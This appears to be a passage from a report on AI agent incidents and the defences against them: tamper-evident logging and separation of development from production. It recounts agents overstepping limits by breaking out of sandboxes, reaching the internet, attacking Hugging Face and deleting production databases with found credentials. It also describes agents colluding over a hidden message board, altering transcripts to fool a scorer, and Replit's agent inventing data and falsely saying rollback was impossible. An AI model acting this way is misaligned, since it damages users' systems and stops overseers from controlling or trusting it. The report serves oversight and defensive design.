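The third lesson is essentially the adversarial assumption. AISI used close network controls in all its other evaluations but made an exception here because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI was running such a test without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

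### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents and took much longer to detect. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. From May, agents in training and testing used this server to leave each other messages and, later, to reach the internet. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of the activity that followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

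The dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people or monitoring noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped the activity |
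| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and closed known routes, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
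| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym runs and investigating |
| 20 July | Responders connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion | Told Hugging Face and began containment |
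| 21 July | | Disclosed its involvement publicly |

The decision on 27 June not to stop the run is the hardest to explain. Responders had read an accurate record and had already worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On 5 July, the leaders handling the response still did not know that the message board existed, and they treated the compromise as a security flaw to repair. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the messages, but by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

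Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems by exploiting flaws in its software and using login credentials they had found exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. Most of the agents were looking for information about how ExploitGym was scored. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

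### Two companies' records

Agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure set off the company's alert of 19 July. OpenAI's report describes these attacks as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have sounded, and OpenAI might have learned of its role in the intrusion only from Hugging Face.

The two companies discovered the connection when they compared their records, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

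Advocates of visibility recommend agent identifiers, which might have shortened that week by showing Hugging Face whose agents it was dealing with. But these agents were using other people's credentials, and an agent that does this can't be relied on to identify itself. An identifier would have helped only if OpenAI's network had attached it to outgoing traffic without the agents' cooperation. Even that might have failed, because the agents had found routes that the network was not supposed to allow.

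The agents could have reported the attack themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board up to 13 July and about 700 of them joined the attack. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six real examples of an agent considering whether to alert people, and none of those agents did. Some concluded that reporting was not part of their task, and some saw no way to do it.

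Agents often stated in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope, and the investigators found no agent that had decided the attack was permitted, so the attack was not a misunderstanding of the task. One agent reasoned that the attack went beyond what was intended, but that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few agents held back. One refused to join activity it recognised as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan social engineering.

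OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Anthropic believes its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour at AISI immediately. Both claims are plausible because the transcripts contain so much explicit evidence, but the companies made them after they knew what to look for. The claims also raise the question of why agents with weaker restrictions than any released product had less monitoring.

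### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as the company's report. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

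OpenAI set the period for the reviewers to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The last question, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The test had contributed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own analysis supports this, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

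The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement. It also excluded the events in May and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The outside investigators could therefore explain in detail how the agents organised themselves, but not why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June. The public's information about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

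### Access and redaction

The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time, and they substantially revised their report as a result. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. They also received 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the internal research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

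To test whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The check is useful for finding gaps, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both. Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld relevant transcripts, and the investigators praise its staff for their openness.

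OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. As a partial safeguard, the investigators attached a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers can therefore see roughly where information is missing, but not what it was. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

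### Altered transcripts and an AI investigator

About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts reviewed contained small tests in which agents altered parts of their own transcripts. Their stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people, but OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the alterations could not have worked. The alterations that the investigators noticed were obvious, and they found no case in which an agent had managed to erase an earlier entry, though they could not rule out subtler changes.

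Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run the same model. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught any. They spot-checked the results and believe that an inquiry of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

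Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI would presumably have had to let it process confidential transcripts. Even running a second model on a sample would have shown how much the conclusions depended on Sol.

These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. A biased analyst matters little when the investigators quote an agent that knew it was attacking an unrelated company, or point to messages that show agents dividing up the work, because a person can check the text. But the investigators also report that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks and only rarely about hiding from people. The second part of that finding depends on Sol having recognised concealment wherever it occurred, in transcripts that some agents had tampered with, so it is weak evidence that the agents were not trying to deceive their overseers.

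The inquiry also could not establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering those questions would require access to the model and its training records. An inquiry into the missed warnings would also need access to the staff's messages and decisions, and the freedom to choose which dates to examine.

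AISI said in August that it intended to have METR independently review the incident at AISI, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope. No review appears to have been published by early December 2026. The analyses published on 23 October came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model. Both focused on the model's behaviour, so no outsider has yet examined why AISI was not watching the agents as they worked.

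## Can a record be kept that the agent cannot falsify?

After the July incidents, the outside investigators at OpenAI relied on transcripts that some agents had altered, and could check them only against other data from the same company. Better logging can solve much of this problem, because an agent cannot rewrite a record that other software writes and stores where the agent has no access. Ensuring that every action reaches the record is much harder.

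### What a reliable record needs

A reliable record was true when written, is complete, has not been altered since, and can be traced to whoever acted. A technique that secures one of these properties often does nothing to secure the others.

In the invented staging example, the log would be false if it listed "orders_old" as the deleted table, and incomplete if it left out the deletion or important details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor knows that the call happened but cannot reconstruct it.

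*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that a record tie together who acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence. Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to deny or change any of these later without detection. Shared accounts undermine attribution. In the email example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent was not the only user of the account, so a person may have sent the message missing from the agent's log.

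| Technique | True when written | Complete | Unaltered since | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by the log's own writer | No | No | Only against people who cannot rebuild the chain | No |
| Hash chain whose latest value someone else holds | No | No | Yes, up to that value | No |
| Secret key that changes after every entry | No | No | Yes, for entries made before a break-in, except that an intruder may cut off the end | To the logging machine |
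| Gateway that every action must cross | Yes, for what the gateway can see | Yes, if there is no way around it | Only with added protection | To the credential the agent used |
| Receipt signed by the receiving service | Yes, if the service is honest | Only for services that take part | Yes, once published | To the service and the agent's credential |

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single letter changes the value, and with a good function nobody can find a second text that produces the same one. A hash chain stores each log entry e_i with the value

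h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. The chain begins from a fixed value, h_0. Each value depends on the one before it, so the last value depends on every entry in the log.

The table applies this to four entries from the staging example. The values are invented and much shorter than real ones. The last column shows what the chain would contain if entry 2 named "orders_old" instead.

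| Entry | Calculation | Original value | Value with entry 2 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tables | H(h_0 \|\| e_1) | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. Delete "orders" | H(h_1 \|\| e_2) | b27c | 61d0 |
| 3. Rerun the update | H(h_2 \|\| e_3) | 08e5 | 9ac2 |
| 4. Load the order page | H(h_3 \|\| e_4) | d41b | 5e77 |

Suppose someone later edits entry 2 to hide the mistake. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 61d0, but the log contains b27c, so the edit is obvious. Replacing b27c with 61d0 only moves the mismatch to entry 3.

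Anyone who can edit the whole log can recalculate every later value and produce a valid chain ending in 5e77. Only someone who had kept d41b elsewhere could then tell that the log had changed. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in its released software, where a single administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. The chain therefore reveals accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

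The chain also does not protect against an entry that was false from the start. If the logging software had originally written "orders_old", the chain would preserve the error. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made aider's software omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

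A log that omits an action also passes the check. If the deletion never reaches the log, the software links the rerun to the listing of the tables, which produces a valid chain of three entries.

Someone could also cut entries 3 and 4 from the finished log. The remaining chain would end in b27c and pass every check, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To notice the cut, an auditor needs the latest value or the number of entries from another source.

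Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much storing a chain's values elsewhere helps to detect tampering. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A simple chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the last entry, which has no successor to expose a change. It also never revealed a rebuilt history. The researchers detected all the tampering when, after every 100 events, they published a value to a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

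This protection adds little delay. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network but $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. An agent that performs one action a second could have up to 100 seconds of unprotected entries at any moment. Most of the test events were synthetic, and only 38 came from real coding runs.

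Few deployers need a blockchain. For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain enough if the company keeps it on storage that nobody can overwrite. A blockchain is more useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the hash values.

### Entries written before a break-in

An intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log can usually find its secret keys. Forward integrity means that even with those keys, the intruder cannot change earlier entries without detection. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining this property for audit logs. Bellare and Yee's 2003 paper, *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, sets out methods for achieving it.

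*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines forward integrity with a hash chain. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A_0, which a trusted machine elsewhere also holds. After each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to compute a code from the latest chain value. It then replaces the key with the key's hash, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and destroys the old key.

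An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but cannot work out the earlier keys, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The intruder therefore cannot forge the codes on earlier entries. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can calculate every key and check the whole log.

After the break-in, the machine will record whatever the intruder wants. The method also cannot stop an intruder from deleting old entries, but it can reveal the deletion. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommend hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disk or a printer. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) also recommends non-rewritable hardware for investigators who want to recover the original entries as well as detect changes.

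Ma and Tsudik found that an intruder could still cut off the most recent entries, which are the ones most likely to show the break-in. The trusted machine would not detect this unless it knew how long the log should be. To prevent it, they merge each new entry's signature into a single running signature and erase the separate one, so an intruder cannot remove an entry's contribution to the running signature.

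Forward integrity assumes a trustworthy period before the break-in. If an agent controls its own log from the start, no such period exists. The method is more useful when separate software keeps the log and the agent later breaks into that software, much as OpenAI's agents took control of a package server. Entries made before the break-in would remain good evidence.

A simpler option is to send each log entry to a trusted machine as soon as the logging machine creates it. Schneier and Kelsey write that this is possible when the logging machine has a constant, reliable connection to the trusted one. They designed their method for machines without such a connection. Most business agents already need a network connection to reach their model and tools, so their deployers can usually use the simpler option.

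### Who writes the log

Cryptography protects an entry only after it is written, so whether the record is true and complete depends mainly on the writer. The agent is the least reliable writer, and the six security agencies advise preventing it from writing to logs, but ordinary practice falls well short of that. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a plain log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

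A record is harder to falsify if the software that runs the agent writes it, rather than the agent itself. In the design from *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), this software carries out each tool call and signs a receipt with a key that the model cannot reach. If the agent claims to have searched a mailbox and no receipt exists, the claim is false. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing into a separate process between the agent and its tools. It also provides no function for signing the model's own text, so an agent cannot pass off its account of an action as a receipt.

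Such receipts would expose many invented actions, but they depend on the software that runs the agent to record everything, and it sometimes fails to do so even without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps caused by this or one similar fault in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the agent's software.

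Researchers examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the running software wrote the records. Careful reading did not reliably reveal alterations to such records. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37% of the alterations.

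Comparing each record with the second log worked far better. On one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The second log recorded what passed between the running software and the model, and what the software did to its surroundings. It exactly matched the model provider's own copy of every call. The researchers controlled the second log in these tests. In a company the deployer probably would, and that arrangement protects against the agent and faulty software but not against a dishonest deployer.

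A gateway is a checkpoint between the agent and the outside world. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which covers agents in financial services, describes a gateway that numbers every event in a case. A missing number reveals an omission, and the system sends any case with an incomplete record to a person before the outcome takes effect. The paper proves that this check works, but only if every action passes through the gateway. An action that takes another route never receives a number, so it leaves no gap in the numbering.

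That condition is hard to guarantee, as OpenAI found when its agents reached the internet through routes the network was not supposed to allow. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had switched off the recording. They have not built this, and an agent with another way out would still bypass the gateway.

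The receiving system often holds the best evidence of what an agent did. A bank knows which payments it made, whatever the agent's software recorded. But the bank's records cover only its own part of the task, and the bank may not know that the customer was an agent. Some receiving systems also let users change the evidence, as GitHub did when the agent in the AISI incident edited its posts.

A company may therefore need several of these records to support a claim about its agent. Suppose the company states that a person approves every external email the agent sends. One unapproved email would disprove the claim, but to confirm it, an auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any exception. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signatures and hash chains on the agent's own log cannot establish such a claim, because they cannot reveal an event that was never logged.

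Approvals also need to be recorded independently of the agent. In the paper's worked example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email to a press address, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. The confirmation came from the agent's own interface, so it could not show that a person had authorised the email.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

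Even a gateway usually belongs to the deployer. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes Sello, a system for an owner (Figuera's term for the principal) who trusts neither the agent nor the company that runs it. The owner relies on the services the agent uses, such as a bank or a booking site. Each service signs a receipt for what it did and publishes the receipt in encrypted form.

The process has five steps:

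1. The agent calls a service and presents a token that authorises it to act. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The service checks the token and either carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with its own key.
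4. The service sends the receipt to a public log that allows additions but no changes. Independent witnesses countersign the state of the log, so its operator cannot quietly rewrite it.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor the deployer has the service's signing key, so neither can forge or alter a receipt. A valid receipt proves that the service vouched for the action, which is strong evidence if the service has no reason to lie. The standard receipt contains only hashes of the messages, so it may not reveal exactly what the agent sent. If the deployer destroys the only copy of a message, the owner knows that the agent made a request but not what the request contained.

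If a service doesn't take part, the owner gets no receipt from it, so an agent that uses only such services looks the same as one that has done nothing. Figuera suggests that chosen services could send regular signals even when the agent hasn't called them, so that a missing signal would suggest someone was suppressing receipts. The current version does not include these signals, and they would not help with services outside the scheme.

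A service that colludes with the deployer can sign false receipts. The owner may still discover the lie if the action should have involved several services. For example, a fake purchase might have a receipt from the shop but none from the bank. If all the services collude, the system cannot detect the false receipts.

The public log could also withhold receipts. If it returns only 10 of the 20 receipts that match a search, those 10 will still pass every check. An owner who needs a complete set has to download the whole log, search several independent logs, or use a log that certifies its answers as complete. Sello does not yet offer this certification.

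On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to send the receipt to a public log. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle. Figuera puts adoption at zero, because services have little reason to produce receipts for other companies' agents. That could change if the law required receipts or if payment systems would not settle transactions without them.

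Some products sign records of agents' actions, but the signing software usually belongs to the operator. Pipelock, for instance, runs a signer beside the agent, and a version with an independent witness is only planned. Signet lets a tool server sign its own receipts but doesn't publish them in a public log.

Most deployers can get much of the benefit from the records that banks, databases and mail gateways already keep. Signed receipts add the most when the owner has reason to doubt the deployer as well as the agent.

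### What a perfect record of actions leaves out

Even a complete and accurate record of an agent's actions doesn't show why the agent took them. The staging database records that the agent deleted "orders", but not that it meant to delete "orders_old". Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude reasoning traces from their recorder, noting that traces differ between models, may contain private information, and may be something the model's provider forbids customers to log. Similarly, an approval record shows that a person agreed to an action, but not that the person understood it.

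Some legal questions also depend on facts that a simple log lacks. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the example of whether protected data left a controlled environment. A log may show that the agent sent a file, but not what kind of data the file contained or whether the destination was outside that environment. A log may also show that an action went ahead, but not whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it.

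Harm can also build up over many permitted steps. Suppose a bank's agent reads a confidential file about a merger on Monday, and on Thursday recommends shares in one of the companies to another client. Its permissions may allow both actions, but the recommendation is a problem if it drew on the file, and a list of separate actions does not show whether it did.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record which sources each action used and which agent requested it. In a simulated incident, a text search of a plain log for a safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records returned only the relevant one. Software can establish that the agent opened a merger file, but not that the file influenced its recommendation. An investigator also still has to suspect the recommendation before tracing it to its sources.

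Detailed logs also put privacy at risk, since they may contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends logging selectively and controlling who can read the logs. A permanent log makes mistakes harder to correct, because removing one person's data from a hash chain breaks the chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by putting only hashes and basic details in the chain and storing the encrypted contents elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. To erase an event while leaving the chain intact, the company makes its contents permanently unreadable. It must destroy the event's key and also destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the event's key. Whether this satisfies European data protection law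 depends on the circumstances, including whether the remaining details still identify someone.

Encryption also leaves some information exposed. In Figuera's system, anyone can see which service signed a receipt. Someone who obtained an agent's token could find all its receipts and, even without being able to read them, learn that the agent had contacted a debt adviser or a fertility clinic.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed to check a particular claim, with limits on access and on how long the company keeps them. This reduces the exposure, but the company has to decide in advance what it may need to prove. For example, a mail gateway that stores only recipients and attachment hashes can help establish whether someone approved an email, but not whether its text gave away a client's secret.

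## Does separating development from production contain the damage?

Separating development from production aims to prevent damage that a record cannot undo, such as deleted data, by keeping an agent that builds and tests software away from the systems customers use. It would have prevented or reduced most of the best-known losses involving agents since 2025. In one of those cases, however, the agent was already working in staging and reached production with a credential it found in a file. How well separation contains the damage therefore depends on how much can still pass between the two environments.

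### Replit's shared database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent 12 days building an app with Replit's agent, which writes software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database anyway. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025).

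heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time. According to the agent's later account, the database looked empty, so it ran a command that updates a database's structure. This is routine in a development database, where it puts only test data at risk, but here it destroyed live records. The app was only a demonstration, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

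The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one and it worked. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he had since learned. A more trusting user might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

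The agent had also invented records, and Lemkin's own posts place this before the deletion, although some reports make it look like an attempt to cover the deletion up. On 17 July he complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data", according to TechTarget, and he first posted about the deletion on 18 July. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates the complaint a day later but also places it before the deletion. Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* traces the first invented people to day four.

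So the agent did not create those records to hide the deletion. It may have been hiding bugs, as Lemkin believed, or filling an unfinished app with sample data. Sample data is normal in development, but in a shared database it mixes with real customers' records. The sample data explanation would not account for the false test results that Lemkin also complained about.

### A staging task at PocketOS

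PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was fixing a routine problem in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

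The credential was meant for managing website domains, but Railway gave every credential of this kind full powers, Mondaq notes. PocketOS therefore kept its environments separate but not the access to them. Written rules did not help either because, like Lemkin's freeze, they were only text that the agent could disregard. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports Crane's statement that Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules had failed at the same time.

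About a week after the deletion, Techzine reported that PocketOS's newest restore point was months old and that the company could not fully recover data created since then. But according to later accounts by Mondaq and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, PocketOS eventually got its data back, after more than 30 hours of disruption. In the meantime, some rental companies could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

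A similar deletion had come to light the month before. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the learning community DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a website to a new server. The agent ran commands that deleted the production systems and their backups, which held two and a half years of data, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026).

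### Two disputed cases

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a summary in The Standard.

Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error in configuring a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a job. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

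Whichever explanation is right, the engineers' tool had enough access to delete a live system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and did not need a second person's approval. If Amazon is right that any tool could have done this, the case for limiting access is stronger, because the limit would also protect against ordinary scripts and engineers' mistakes.

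The evidence is weaker in a Swedish case from October 2026. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, first denied that an AI agent had acted independently. After an investigation, it blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

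TV4 has not published the details, so it is unclear what deleted the files, but nobody disputes that the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, but the company has to edit the season again, which moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

### Building the separation

In the invented staging example, the online shop lost a table that it could easily recreate. Several measures together would keep such mistakes cheap.

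The shop first puts production in its own account with the cloud provider, on its own network, with no route to it from staging. A command meant for the staging database then cannot reach the production one, even if the agent confuses their names. A separate production database would have saved Lemkin's records, but separate accounts might not have saved PocketOS's, because a stray credential for the production account may work from anywhere.

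The agent's credential should work only in the staging account and expire soon after the task ends. If the credential at PocketOS had allowed changes only to website domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the storage volume. A narrower role would also have stopped Kiro. Expiry offers little protection during the task, since an agent can do a lot of damage in nine seconds, but it disables forgotten credentials, such as one a developer left in a file months earlier.

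Developers often give agents production access because they need realistic data. A masked copy of the production data keeps its structure but replaces names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones. The replacements have to be consistent, so that a customer has the same invented name in the orders and payments tables. Otherwise tests may fail because of mismatched data rather than a fault in the software. Masking removes one reason for giving an agent production access and limits what the agent can leak, though it would not have prevented any of these deletions. An unusual order on a known date may still identify the customer.

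Finished work should reach production through a release pipeline, a program that tests approved code and installs it. The pipeline has its own credential, so the agent never needs one that can change production. The agent proposes a change, someone other than the developer who assigned the task approves it, and the pipeline installs exactly the approved version. This process might have stopped Kiro, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It might also have stopped Grigorev's agent, if the reviewer had seen a list of everything the commands would delete.

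A pipeline also makes a code freeze enforceable, because a team can switch the pipeline off. Lemkin could only tell the agent to observe the freeze. He posted that users of tools like Replit had no way to enforce one, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

Reviewers will approve some deletions by mistake, and delayed deletion leaves time to reverse them. The provider makes the data unavailable at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway added a delay after the PocketOS incident, and Replit now keeps a removed production database for seven days. If storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a 500-gigabyte database for an extra week costs about $12. But the agent's credential must not let it cancel the wait, and the delay does not help if the agent overwrites records instead of removing the database.

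To recover overwritten records, the shop needs backups kept under an account that no staging or production credential can change. Such backups would have shortened the PocketOS outage and preserved Grigorev's data. At Mastiff, a trial restore might have revealed the fault in the backup system before anyone needed a backup. If the shop makes a backup every six hours, it could still lose up to six hours of orders, or three on average. Someone also has to know how to restore a backup without relying on the agent's advice.

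Finally, the staging network should block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved destinations. This would have stopped the agent at AISI from posting on GitHub, unless GitHub was on the list as a source of software. In that case, AISI would have needed a narrower rule, such as allowing downloads but not posts. Blocking connections could also have stopped the PocketOS agent if the agent had been running on a network with no access to Railway's storage controls.

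### What still crosses over

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to isolate agents and strictly control interactions between environments, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Some interaction has to remain, because software built in development has to move to production before it can be used.

Replit's agent can still affect production data through the code it writes, even after the company redesigned its service. According to Replit's current documentation, each app has a development database, which the agent can change, and a production database, which it cannot change directly. But once the user publishes the app, the agent's code runs with access to the production database. If the agent writes a faulty routine for removing inactive customers, the published app may delete active ones. A spokesperson's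 2025 statement to The Cyber Express that the agent could not modify production data "under any circumstance" is therefore true only of direct changes.

Publishing also applies changes in the database's structure to production. If the agent removes a column in development, publishing removes it from production, along with its data. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of production, and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column, the user has to confirm that it is a rename, or Replit deletes the data. This safeguard depends on the user understanding the question, but Replit markets its service to people who cannot code.

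Some protections, by contrast, do not reach production. Replit does not copy triggers, small programs inside a database that run when data changes. Suppose the agent creates a trigger in development that blocks the deletion of paid orders. Tests in development will pass, but the production database will lack the block. A test on the temporary copy could reveal this if somebody thinks to try deleting a paid order there.

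Data can move in both directions between development and production. Replit lets some users fill a new production database with their development data, and warns that this data may include test accounts and sample records. Records of invented people, like those in Lemkin's app, could reach production this way. The agent can also read production data through a constantly updated copy. The agent cannot damage the original, but if it also has internet access, it could disclose customers' details.

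Credentials can connect environments without anyone noticing. Replit separates only the databases it manages, so users who connect an outside database have to restrict access to it themselves. Copying some older Replit apps also copied the credential for the app's database, so the original and the copy, including their published versions, used the same data. A user experimenting on the copy could have changed the original's live records. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss.

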